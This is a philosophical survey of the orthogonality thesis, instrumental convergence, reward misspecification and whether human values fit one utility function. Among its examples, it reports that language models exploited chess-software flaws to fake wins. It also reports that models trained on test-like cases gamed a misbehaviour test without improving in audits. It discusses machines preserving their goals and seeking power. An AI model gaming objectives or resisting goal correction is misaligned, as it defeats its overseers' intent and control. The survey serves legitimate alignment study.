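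Sylvan also argues that something is wrong with treating one's own actions as mere means. A factory worker who sees no value in a task and does it only for the pay has to push himself through it, almost as if operating a puppet. Sylvan calls this alienation and doubts that reason would require it. On this view, a rational person does things for the sake of values such as truth or happiness, and the smaller steps share in the meaning of the larger activity.

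Sylvan also argues from the assumption that being rational always makes an intention better in some way. If an intention were rational only because it served an end, it would have served nothing whenever the plan failed. If the plan succeeded, the end would be no better for having come from a rational intention, just as a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

The argument from parts and preconditions depends on a narrow definition of "means". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both as means, so playing one measure is a means to playing a sonata, and registering for a conference is a means to attending it. On that definition, the toy house is again a case of means–end reasoning. The argument about alienation doesn't depend on the definition, but it is less persuasive for dull tasks than for whole lives. Filling in a tax form only to avoid a fine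 seems sensible enough.

Sylvan leaves open whether reason excludes some values. An action can be rational relative to a person's values even if there are decisive objections to those values. Sylvan challenges the permission claim only indirectly. Its defenders often treat efficiency as the one secure part of rationality and ask their critics to justify everything else. If Sylvan is right, efficiency needs justifying too, and the justification refers to what the agent values.

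### Machines with pointless ends

Two philosophers, Wright and Sparks (2023), apply the case for substantive rationality to AI in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. They welcome Russell's proposal that machines should learn people's objectives, but want him to go further because people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. They think a machine should be able to judge which ends are good, and that one which serves pointless ends efficiently "isn't really an intelligent machine", even if it gives people exactly what they want.

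Wright and Sparks want researchers to design machines that respond to reasons for adopting ends, though they don't ask for machines with free will or moral virtue. They think this would also improve Russell's account of uncertainty. Russell relies on uncertainty to make a machine ask for guidance and let people switch it off. Wright and Sparks find this ad hoc. A machine trying to work out what there is good reason to do would have an independent motive for caution, since it could be wrong about that.

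Anyone who measures intelligence by success at given goals would call an efficient sand-counter intelligent, but Wright and Sparks would not. This looks like a dispute about a word, because without the word both sides can agree that the machine plans well and doesn't evaluate whether the count is worth making. They can also agree about how it will behave and how dangerous it is, and refusing to call it intelligent doesn't make it any easier to stop.

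However, two disagreements would remain. One is about what researchers should build, since Wright and Sparks doubt that making such machines more efficient always counts as progress. The other is about whether the sand-counter is missing anything. It is missing something only if there are reasons for and against final goals, in which case it can't detect part of what matters when choosing, much as a machine without a camera can't detect colour. Parfit and the Humeans disagree about whether such reasons exist, and changing the definition of intelligence can't settle that dispute. It is a separate question whether a very capable machine would come to notice such reasons if they exist.

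### What a defender must believe about reasons

The permission claim is easy to defend if "irrational" applies only to preferences that conflict with one another. Jollimore comes close to this usage when he says that someone who refuses to accept scientific evidence may be unreasonable, but that it is a stretch to call the refusal irrational. On this reading, the claim is nearly true by definition. But it is also compatible with the madman having overwhelming reasons not to start a nuclear war, even if starting one is all he cares about, so it can't support the idea that the choice of a goal is arbitrary.

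To support that idea, a defender must claim that an agent has no reason for or against a final goal except its relation to other things the agent cares about. On this view, if the madman's desires are consistent, other people can condemn him, lock him up or disconnect the button, but they can't truthfully tell him that he has a reason not to press it. Likewise, if Parfit's man on Monday is fully informed and nothing he cares about is at stake, the agony he will feel tomorrow gives him no reason to avoid it.

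A Humean must also reject an alternative that the philosopher Thomas Nagel described. According to Cullity and Gaut, Nagel accepted that everyone who acts has some desire to act. But when a man sees that a stranger is in pain and wants to help, recognizing the pain may have produced his desire. The fact that a desire is always present doesn't show that it has to come first. The Humean needs a separate argument that noticing a reason can never create a new final goal.

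Finally, the defender has to hold that consistency binds every agent, including those who don't care about it. Hume's argument would remove that requirement along with all the others. Dreier explains how the means–end rule could bind everyone, but his argument doesn't cover the other axioms, and it gives no reason to deny that a pain could bind us in the same way. The implication about the agony is the hardest part of this position to accept. Someone should reject the permission claim if they are more confident that tomorrow's agony gives the man a reason than that all reasons come from desires.

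## Could an intelligent machine have any goal, and can its makers choose it?

A machine might be brilliant at counting sand for its own sake, even if that goal is irrational. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that such machines could exist: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so an agent's position along one doesn't determine its position along the other. This possibility claim doesn't imply that counting sand is a reasonable goal, or that anybody will build a machine that has it.

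### What a denier has to accept

Stuart Armstrong gives the fullest defence in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis is false if we take it literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, like the desire to be stupid that Bostrom mentions. Others are so complicated that an agent could hardly function with them, such as a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down. Leaving these aside, Armstrong claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. In an earlier draft, posted online as *General purpose intelligence*, he also claimed that people able to build human-level AI could give it more or less any goal. In the published paper, he makes the weaker claim that there is "extremely little constraint" on the goals such machines could have.

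Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that is about as good at collecting reward as any agent could be. It works with any reward signal, including one that pays for counted grains, but it needs more computation than any real computer can do. So Armstrong imagines giving this impossible agent the job of designing a real machine that counts sand efficiently. Someone who thinks that no such machine can exist must also believe that:

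- the impossible designer would fail, whatever its resources;
- a human society that badly wanted to build the machine would fail, even with a million years to try;
- no course of training and no evolutionary history could produce the machine;
- a human society that badly wanted the sand counted could not organise itself to do it efficiently.

The last of these is especially hard to believe, since people organise themselves to do all sorts of odd things. But the list is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Armstrong says, the later claims follow from the denial that an efficient sand-counter can exist. Anyone with a good argument for that denial would expect the designer to fail too. The list does show how much the denier is claiming, which is a reason to ask for that argument.

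Armstrong's argument about oracles seems better. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connect one to an ordinary machine whose goal is to count grains of sand. The machine uses the oracle to find out how many grains it would count under each of its plans, then carries out the best one. Together they make a very capable sand-counter, provided that the machine can generate good plans or get them from the oracle. Anyone who denies that an intelligent machine could have this goal has to say either that nobody could build an oracle or that it would stop working when a sand-counter consulted it.

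Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligent machines. One is "convergence", where every such machine that people design ends up with one of a few goals. The other is "incompleteness", where such machines could not have goals from some large categories. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, partly because designers who wanted other goals would do everything they could to prevent it. He grants that his case against incompleteness is weaker.

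### Does a strange goal make a machine less capable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes two forms of the thesis because a machine with a strange goal might be possible but always worse at planning than one with a sensible goal. The weak form is only that a machine with a strange goal is possible. The strong form is that a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it.

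Yudkowsky supports the strong form by imagining that aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a lot of them, and we would remember to eat and do scientific research if it led to better factories. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it should be able to answer them equally well. Neither we nor the machine could achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

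The strong form would be false if a machine had to overlook how pointless paperclips were in order to keep wanting them, and if this blind spot made it a worse planner than someone who made them for money. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect this. He points to mathematical models in which agents can examine and rewrite themselves and the designer can choose any utility function. But these models need impractical amounts of computing time, so they are limited evidence about machines that people could build.

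### Instrumental and general intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis when intelligence means skill at achieving given goals. They object to how others use it in arguing that AI threatens human survival. Their objection runs:

1. The usual argument has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
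2. The argument is valid only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises.
3. If it means general intelligence, the kind people have, the premise about goals is false, because a generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and revise them.
4. If it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals, the premise about control is false, because the agent would never look beyond its task.
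5. So the argument is unsound whichever meaning we choose.

Programs that play Go better than any human illustrate step 4. They are no threat, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved program, AlphaGo+++. To be dangerous, it must be able to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everybody would improve its chances, but it must never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this division between the thoughts it can and can't have is arbitrary.

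The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the usual argument in a 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon. The natural objection is to step 3, because considering whether to give up a goal is different from giving it up. AlphaGo+++ could understand every thought on their list, and might need to in order to predict its opponents. But it needs some standard to decide whether to keep playing Go, and if winning at Go is all it wants, that standard will favour Go. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a paperclip-making machine could predict everything people will say about right and wrong, yet choose its actions only by the number of paperclips they produce.

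Müller and Cannon anticipate some of this. They say a defender who thinks no goal is better than any other should admit to being a relativist, and a defender who thinks otherwise has to explain how a machine could see that its goal was wrong and not care. Yudkowsky would reject the first charge, because if the machine never considers what is justified when it acts, its behaviour is no evidence about whether anything is justified. The second charge is more serious for people who believe that nobody can truly understand a moral reason without being moved by it. They could still accept that the machine predicts and plans very well, but say it doesn't understand morality.

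Müller and Cannon also point out that people revise their goals. But people usually have several goals and revise one in light of the others. A machine with a single final goal might have nothing to revise it by. To refute the possibility claim, they would have to show that every generally intelligent agent would give up a goal like sand-counting, and the human example doesn't show this. The example is still a good reason not to assume that a machine will keep the goal it starts with.

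### Must a rational machine keep its goal?

Bostrom argues that most intelligent agents will try to keep their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Yudkowsky gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he can foresee the murders and doesn't want them to happen.

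Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Suppose the sand-counter could erase its interest in sand on Monday night. Their argument is roughly:

1. Instrumental rationality requires an agent only to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. On Tuesday the machine no longer has the goal of counting sand, so it violates no requirement by leaving the sand alone.
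3. On Monday it still has the goal, but it hasn't yet failed to achieve it.
4. So at no time is the machine instrumentally irrational.

This is compatible with the fact that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and it isn't a prediction that machines will drop their goals.

Critics reply that the machine makes its mistake on Monday night, when it still wants the sand counted and gives up something it needs for that purpose. The three philosophers answer that abandoning a goal can't make anyone fail at it while they still have it, because the failure comes later. But an action can be irrational before it leads to failure. Someone who wants to catch tomorrow's only ferry is already acting irrationally if she burns her ticket tonight.

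Suppose the machine counts a million grains of sand a day. Over Monday and Tuesday, it counts two million grains if it keeps its goal and one million if it erases the goal after Monday. If on Monday it prefers a higher total over the two days, expected utility theory requires it to keep the goal. But if it cares about the total only while it wants sand counted, as a diner may want cake only while she feels like eating it, it loses nothing by changing its goal. The axioms allow both kinds of preference, so consistency alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Bostrom's argument still seems right for goals about how the world turns out, which are the ones that worry people most.

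Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even when an agent's desires are random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve them. But a bias can be small, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) concedes in response to Gallow's work that knowing an incentive's direction without its size isn't enough to predict behaviour. A tendency to protect goals would be useful to a machine's makers only if they had given it the right goal, since the machine would protect a mistaken one too.

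### Why a possible goal may be neither likely nor available

The word "orthogonal" can mislead, because people also use it for uncorrelated variables. Intelligence and goals could be strongly correlated among the machines people actually build, even if every combination is possible. Most developers want helpful machines. If helpfulness proved easy to train, most capable machines would be helpful, and the orthogonality thesis would still be true.

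One of Yudkowsky's arguments for the thesis relies on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible minds, so it would be surprising if none of them wanted paperclips. He acknowledges that the same argument would work for almost any property of a mind. The argument also doesn't show how probable a paperclip-maker is, because developers don't pick minds at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that theorems about what agents would do under most possible goals tell us little about how a particular agent will behave.

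*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more modestly that if agents with most possible final goals would seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident, before deploying an agent, that it won't. This seems reasonable while we know little about how training shapes goals, but it should carry less weight as we learn more. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It claims that current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. That claim is about how training works, so it needs evidence from training, because the orthogonality thesis can't support it.

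Bostrom grants that the thesis also doesn't imply that developers can easily give a machine the goal they choose. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful in practice mainly as a warning to designers that intelligence won't guarantee good goals. According to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees some chance that only certain goals would remain stable in powerful machines that reflect on themselves, and worries that goals that are good for people might not be among them.

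### The objective in training and the goal a machine acquires

Developers who try to choose a machine's goal can fail in two ways. They may write down the wrong objective, which researchers call misspecification. Or they may write down an objective that gives the right answer in every training case and still get a machine that has learned a different goal, which is called misgeneralisation.

A chess experiment from 2025 illustrates misspecification. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe how researchers told advanced language models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. The researchers had asked for a win, but what they wanted was a win at chess. (The objective here was an instruction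 to a finished model, but a careless reward in training can go wrong in the same way.)

To see how misgeneralisation differs, suppose a hospital trains its planner on records from a ward where patients go home as soon as they recover and never before. The developers reward recovery and score every case correctly. But a planner that learned to empty beds would get the same rewards. The developers would discover the difference only when the planner could transfer sick patients to another building.

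Real systems make this kind of mistake. Maier and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to associate insects with leaves, and so could fail to recognise an insect against an unusual background. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training older versions of Anthropic's language model Claude directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. The developers wanted good behaviour in general, and the models seem to have learned something narrower. But the audits measured behaviour, so we can't infer from them what goal the models acquired, if any.

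Maier and colleagues argue that some gap is unavoidable. They compare a trained system with the best possible one for its objective and divide the shortfall into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because no network of a given size can match the best possible system. Estimation error arises because the training examples differ from the cases the system will handle later, and optimisation error arises because training ends before it finds the network that best fits the examples. Suppose the best possible hospital planner would misjudge 2% of cases, the best network of the chosen size 3%, the network that best fits the training records 6%, and the trained network 7%. The approximation, estimation and optimisation errors are then 1, 3 and 1 percentage points, a total shortfall of 5 points.

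A trained system almost certainly doesn't achieve its objective perfectly, because the total of these errors can't be negative and in practice is almost never zero. Maier and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their claim that none of the individual errors can be negative isn't quite right. Developers sometimes stop training early to get a network that does better on new cases, which makes the optimisation error negative.

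However, a system can fall short of an objective without having a different goal, just as a chess player who blunders still wants to win. Of the three errors, estimation error has the most to do with goals, because it changes what training rewards, as with the emptied beds. The argument therefore shows that trained systems will be imperfect, but we need further evidence to conclude that they will want the wrong things.

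Maier and colleagues also argue that small gaps can become dangerous when developers optimise hard. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 candidate planners that would each cure between 50 and 90 patients, but a bug adds 10,000 imaginary cures to one planner's score. If the hospital tests ten planners at random and keeps the one with the highest score, it has a 1% chance of choosing the faulty one, but if it tests all 1,000, it is certain to choose it.

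Maier and colleagues cite mathematical results in which optimising a measure harder can stop helping, and eventually make things worse, if extreme errors in the measure are more common than extreme successes at the real goal. They think this condition is a plausible default, because human preferences are complicated and a measure can go wrong in many ways. Since nobody can locate the turning point in advance, they want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. That is a reason for caution, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to tell how close any real system is to the turning point.

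### Would a single fixed objective make a machine less able?

Suppose developers did manage to give a machine exactly one objective. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that this would make it less intelligent:

1. Real situations allow far more courses of action than any machine could examine. Even a chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸.
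2. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore almost all of them and attend to what is relevant.
3. Values pick out what is relevant. Animals have fear, pain and taste, and language models have the many values they absorb from human writing.
4. A strict utility function would exclude all values except one, so the machine would be overwhelmed by possibilities.

Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. He also thinks a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could never carry out a plan to remove every obstacle, because the possible obstacles, from termites to sunspots, are endless.

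Steps 1 and 2 are right, but step 4 doesn't follow from them. Chess programs have a single final objective, and they beat the best human players without examining anything like 10⁸⁸ sequences, by estimating how promising a position is and ignoring most alternatives. These estimates do what Heylighen thinks values must do, but they are only means to winning. A sand-counter could similarly learn to watch for storms because storms sink boats, without caring about storms for their own sake. It also wouldn't need to remove every obstacle, only enough to count the sand.

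Heylighen could answer that the world is much less predictable than a chessboard, and that rules of thumb for one kind of problem often fail for another. This is a good reason to think that a capable sand-counter would need to learn many things, but no reason to think it would need many final goals.

Heylighen's argument is more persuasive about language models. They learn facts and values from the same texts, so developers might find it hard to remove the values without damaging the model's abilities. If so, the strong form of the thesis could fail for these models while the weak form remained true. But Heylighen goes too far when he says there is no chance that a language model would suggest making paperclips out of people. He reasons that nothing in its training would make the idea plausible, but developers now train models to solve problems as well as to imitate human writing. The models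 that tampered with the chess software chose a method that the people who gave them the task would not have accepted.

Heylighen also warns that forcing a language model to maximise one measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes. This is a better objection to a strict objective than the claim that such an objective would make the machine less able, since finding loopholes often takes considerable ability.

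## Can human values be written as one fixed utility function?

Even if developers could give a machine exactly the goal they chose, they would still have to choose one. Under the design claim, they should write down what people value and let the machine optimise it. The standard form is a single utility function that stays fixed while the machine runs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees such a function only for preferences that satisfy its axioms, and human values may not satisfy them.

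### A pay rise that settles nothing

Suppose Maya can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, a choice that the philosopher Joseph Raz discussed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). She knows both lives well and doesn't think either would be better for her. This could mean that the careers are equally good, but there is a way to test that:

1. Law is neither better nor worse for Maya than music.
2. Law with an extra $1,000 a year is better for her than law without it.
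3. Law with the extra $1,000 is still not better for her than music.
4. If law and music were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than music.
5. So law and music are not equally good.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If its premises are true, no utility function can represent Maya's values. If law and music both get 50, law with the pay rise gets slightly more than 50 and so ranks above music. If law and music get different numbers, one already ranks above the other without the pay rise.

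Raz concluded that such options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal in value. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks they can still be compared. She starts with a musical career clearly worse than law and improves it by tiny steps until it is the one Maya is considering. Chang argues that no tiny step could make a career impossible to compare with law if it was comparable before, so the last career must be comparable too. Since it is neither better, worse nor equal, she says that the two are "on a par". Critics compare her step-by-step reasoning to arguing that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. Parity is no easier to fit into a utility function than incommensurability, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

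The best reply is that Maya doesn't know which career is better for her. Perhaps music is slightly better, by more than an extra $1,000 a year would offset. The first premise would then be false, and she could have a utility function that she can't state. This reply is hard to refute, because a person who is unsure and a person with a real gap in her values would say the same things. But it implies that there is an exact salary at which law becomes better for her than music, although nothing Maya cares about seems to determine that salary.

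The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejects a common scale for a different reason. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that it makes sense to value different goods in different ways, as well as to different degrees. People use tools, respect colleagues and love their children, and they often have no good reason to rank all of these together. An economist could answer that they rank them anyway through their choices. A father who turns down overtime to watch his daughter's school play has traded money for something he loves, and with enough choices like this we could calculate his exchange rate, even if the idea of one would disgust him. The economist is right that his disgust doesn't rule out the calculation, but it works only if his choices fit a complete ranking, and Maya's choices don't seem to fit one.

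Maya's preferences can be represented formally with several utility functions. The economist Robert Aumann proposed in 1962 that someone prefers one option to another only if every function in a set ranks it higher. Suppose one function assigns 6 to law, 6.1 to law with the pay rise and 5 to music, while another assigns them 5, 5.1 and 6. Both functions rank the better-paid legal job above the other legal job, but only one ranks music above them, so Maya has no preference between music and either legal job. Whether such gaps are irrational is disputed, but an accurate description of her values has to include them either way.

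### Experiments on indecision

Economists have had trouble detecting these gaps in people's preferences, because most experiments make people choose. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave people 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing their chosen colour. People always knew the contents of Urn A, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Urn B, which a colleague had filled in secret, stayed the same. People could also tick "I am indifferent", and a random device then chose the urn.

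Someone with a definite estimate of their chances with urn B should tick that box at most once. If they put their chances at 50%, they would prefer urn A whenever its odds were better than that and urn B whenever urn A's odds were worse. About half the participants ticked the box more than once. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because hardly anybody did this in another experiment that replaced urn B with a certain payment. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), also rules out the explanation that people distort probabilities.

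However, the gaps in this experiment seem to come from people's beliefs. They didn't know what was in urn B and may have had no single estimate of its contents. A person could lack such an estimate and still have a complete ranking of everything they value.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to separate beliefs from tastes. In their online experiment, more than 1,300 people compared pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. People could rank the two gambles, call them equally good or say that they didn't know. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, predicted from the estimate what that person would choose in a new question, and paid them according to that choice. This gave people a reason to state their preference when they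 knew it, but no reason to guess when they didn't.

In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they couldn't rank a pair of options. When Nielsen and Rigotti told people the probability, about the same share did so. Vague beliefs therefore can't be the main cause, and the researchers think the cause is that people are unsure how much risk they like.

But people reported gaps in only about 3% of comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forcing people to choose gives a fairly good approximation of their tastes in simple experiments, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a utility function. With more complex and ambiguous options, though, the share of people reporting a gap rose to 76%. And when the researchers repeated the questions and made everyone choose, 95% of people reversed at least one preference they had earlier stated as definite. Nielsen and Rigotti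 suspect that people have gaps they are unaware of, but grant that some reversals may be slips or changes of mood.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) supports the same conclusion. Among people who could postpone choosing and sometimes did, most departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating rather than by making contradictory choices. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of them better than a model of fully rational choice.

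This evidence probably understates how hard it is to write down human values. The outcomes of small gambles are in dollars, so they share a common scale. Raz and Anderson expect gaps in people's preferences where there is no such scale, as between a career in law and one in music, and experimenters can't offer people that kind of choice.

### Left both times or right both times

Even complete preferences would have to be expressed in a form a machine can learn from. Reinforcement learning normally uses a reward for each step, and some simple aims can't be expressed that way.

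Suppose a robot in a corridor meets two people, one after the other, and can pass each on the left or the right. We want it to be consistent, so left both times is fine and right both times is fine, but mixing them is bad. Let the rewards for passing the first person on the left and right be a and b, and the rewards for the second person c and d. The totals are:

- left, left: a + c
- right, right: b + d
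- left, right: a + d
- right, left: b + c

If each consistent route is to have a higher total than each mixed one, the two consistent totals must add up to more than the two mixed totals:

(a + c) + (b + d) > (a + d) + (b + c)

But both sides equal a + b + c + d, so no choice of rewards will work. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use a similar two-step case to prove that some tasks have no suitable "Markov" reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened before. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. When they generated small environments and tasks at random, some tasks had no suitable reward function in nearly every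 setting they tried, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function that works in both.

Fairness often has the same structure as the corridor example. A judge who sentences two identical offenders should give both the same sentence, and we may care more about that than about whether the sentence is lenient or harsh. Taking turns, returning favours and keeping promises also depend on what happened earlier.

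The obvious remedy is to give the robot a memory. If its description of its situation includes the side on which it passed the first person, we can reward it for passing the second on the same side. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out how far this remedy extends. The hypothesis, from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is roughly that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards.

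Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over whole histories, meaning everything the agent observes and does. If these preferences satisfy the four utility axioms, there is a utility function u over histories, and the designer can set the reward for each new step to the change in utility that it brings:

reward = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, because the intermediate terms cancel. For the corridor robot, u could be 0 after the first person and, after the second, 1 if the sides match and 0 if they don't. The robot then gets a reward of 1 at the second person for matching and nothing otherwise.

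This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues prove that the reward can depend only on the latest step if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. Roughly, putting the same experience before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them by some factor but may not reverse it. The corridor aim violates this axiom because passing the second person on the left is better after passing the first on the left, but worse after passing the first on the right.

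So the corridor example counts against a narrow kind of reward function, not against utility functions in general. A utility function over whole histories can express far more, including fairness and gratitude. But it can also fit any behaviour, as the example of the robot that never moves showed, so the form alone gives a designer no guidance. The designer also couldn't assign utilities to histories one by one, because a robot that makes 100 choices between left and right has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰. The designer would need a short rule for calculating the utilities, and would have to know what people value to write it.

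Another solution is to use several rewards at once. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), a designer can pick out any set of acceptable policies this way, where a policy fixes one action for each situation. In the corridor, two scores are enough. One adds a point for passing the first person on the left and subtracts one for passing the second on the left, and the other does the reverse. Both scores are 0 on the consistent routes, while on each mixed route one of them is −1, so we can tell the robot to keep both at 0 or above. But the robot is then no longer maximising one number. Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra expressive power requires violating at least one axiom. They show, for example, that maximising one reward while keeping another above a limit can violate both independence and continuity.

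### The reasons behind a preference

People usually prefer things for reasons, and a ranking leaves the reasons out. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a company's accounts look sound and gets two answers, one that mentions a worrying gap in the figures and one that is reassuring. The person prefers the first because it is honest, but the ranking shows only that they chose it.

If the honest answer was also the more cautious one in every comparison the developers collected, the system could learn to be cautious instead of honest, much as the hospital's planner could learn to empty beds. It would then invent doubts about accounts that were clearly in order.

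Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with using preferences to represent values. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts that both describe and evaluate an action, such as honesty. They suggest that AI systems should learn these concepts and how people weigh them, instead of treating preferences as basic.

A defender of utility functions can correctly reply that the function could count honesty as one of its features. Developers could also collect comparisons in which the honest answer is the confident one, so that the data would favour honesty over caution. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a utility function for human values. But developers must already understand honesty to find comparisons that separate it from caution, so the function would record the results of that understanding and could not replace it.

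AI alignment researchers rarely explain what they mean by human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values. While 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, only 9% relied on principles. In total, 87% included some form of utility maximisation, and 91% didn't specify whose values the system should follow.

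Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers about training AI systems on human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations and kept those in which values were a central topic. Papers found this way were likely to rely on preferences, so the 82% may not hold for alignment research as a whole. Readers of the same paper agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined values, but only 53% of the time on whether its account of values was "thick", meaning rooted in a social context. The finding that 3% of the papers had a thick account therefore deserves little weight.

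Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the methods fail. An engineer can make a chatbot more helpful without defining helpfulness. The lack of a definition matters more when someone claims that a system has human values, because the claim can't be checked without one.

### A cycle of moral principles

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley thought that the trouble goes deeper than missing definitions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes results from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several attractive principles there contradict one another. The following numbers illustrate the simplest of the theorems that Eckersley describes, with any welfare above zero meaning a life worth living:

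| Population | Number of people | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1 million | 100 |
| X | 1 million, plus 199 million others | 101 for the million, 1 for the others |
| Y | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 200 million | 3 |

Each of these judgements seems reasonable:

- X is at least as good as W, because the original million are better off and the others have lives worth living.
- Y is at least as good as X, because everyone is equal and the average is higher (2 instead of 1.5).
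- Z is better than Y, because everyone is better off.
- W is at least as good as Z, because a million wonderful lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

A utility function consistent with all four judgements would have to give W a higher number than W, which is impossible. Arrhenius's proof doesn't depend on these particular figures. It assumes only that, for some population of wonderful lives, the last judgement holds however many poor lives there are, and that equality can make up for the loss to the best-off if enough others benefit.

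Eckersley argues that learning values from people won't avoid this. If people make all four judgements when asked about one pair at a time, any single ranking a machine learns from them will contradict at least one of their answers. He concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should be uncertain about some comparisons, rather than have a single complete ranking as their objective.

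He also proves how much uncertainty the cycle requires. If a machine treats some pairs as impossible to compare, it must do so for at least two of the four. With only one such pair, the other three judgements would together imply a ranking of that pair that contradicts the fourth judgement. The machine could instead assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement must have a probability of 1/4 or more of being violated. For a cycle of n judgements, this lower bound is 1/n.

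The natural reply is to give up one of the principles. Ranking populations by total welfare, for instance, gives W a value of 100 million, X 300 million, Y 400 million and Z 600 million. This is a valid utility function, and it contradicts only the judgement that W is at least as good as Z. Some philosophers accept that Z is better, which Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. So Arrhenius's theorem shows that no utility function agrees with everything most of us are inclined to think, but it doesn't rule out that one could be correct.

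Eckersley considers this reply and thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of the disputed conclusions into a machine when experts are so uncertain and there is no political agreement. That seems a good reason for caution, but it concerns who should decide and when, not whether values fit a utility function. He admits that his own proposal also has a problem, since a machine that can't compare two options still has to do something. And if the machine handles its uncertainty by averaging the candidate utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, the average is itself a single utility function, so the contradiction returns.

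Few machines will ever choose between populations of millions, but Eckersley points out that a hospital system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests already trades off people's lifespan, quality of life and fertility. He expects similar conflicts between other values, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, although mathematicians have studied those less.

### What people would want on reflection

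Perhaps the utility function should describe what people would value if they were well informed and had thought everything through, rather than what they value now. Psychologists have evidence that people violate the axioms, and Bowling and colleagues respond with a related distinction between people's goals and how they behave when pursuing them. They argue that irrational behaviour doesn't prove the goals themselves are incoherent.

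This is a strong defence against evidence of simple mistakes. Someone who saw that their four judgements about populations formed a cycle would have to give one up, and might be glad to. But two people could give up different judgements, or the same person might give up a different one if they had seen the cases in a different order. We would then have several coherent sets of idealised values and would need a reason to choose one.

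Reflection also may not close gaps like Maya's. She could think about law and music for ten years and still find them on a par. If she then commits herself to music, she will create a ranking by choosing. A ranking that a machine worked out beforehand would not describe her values, because they didn't yet include one.

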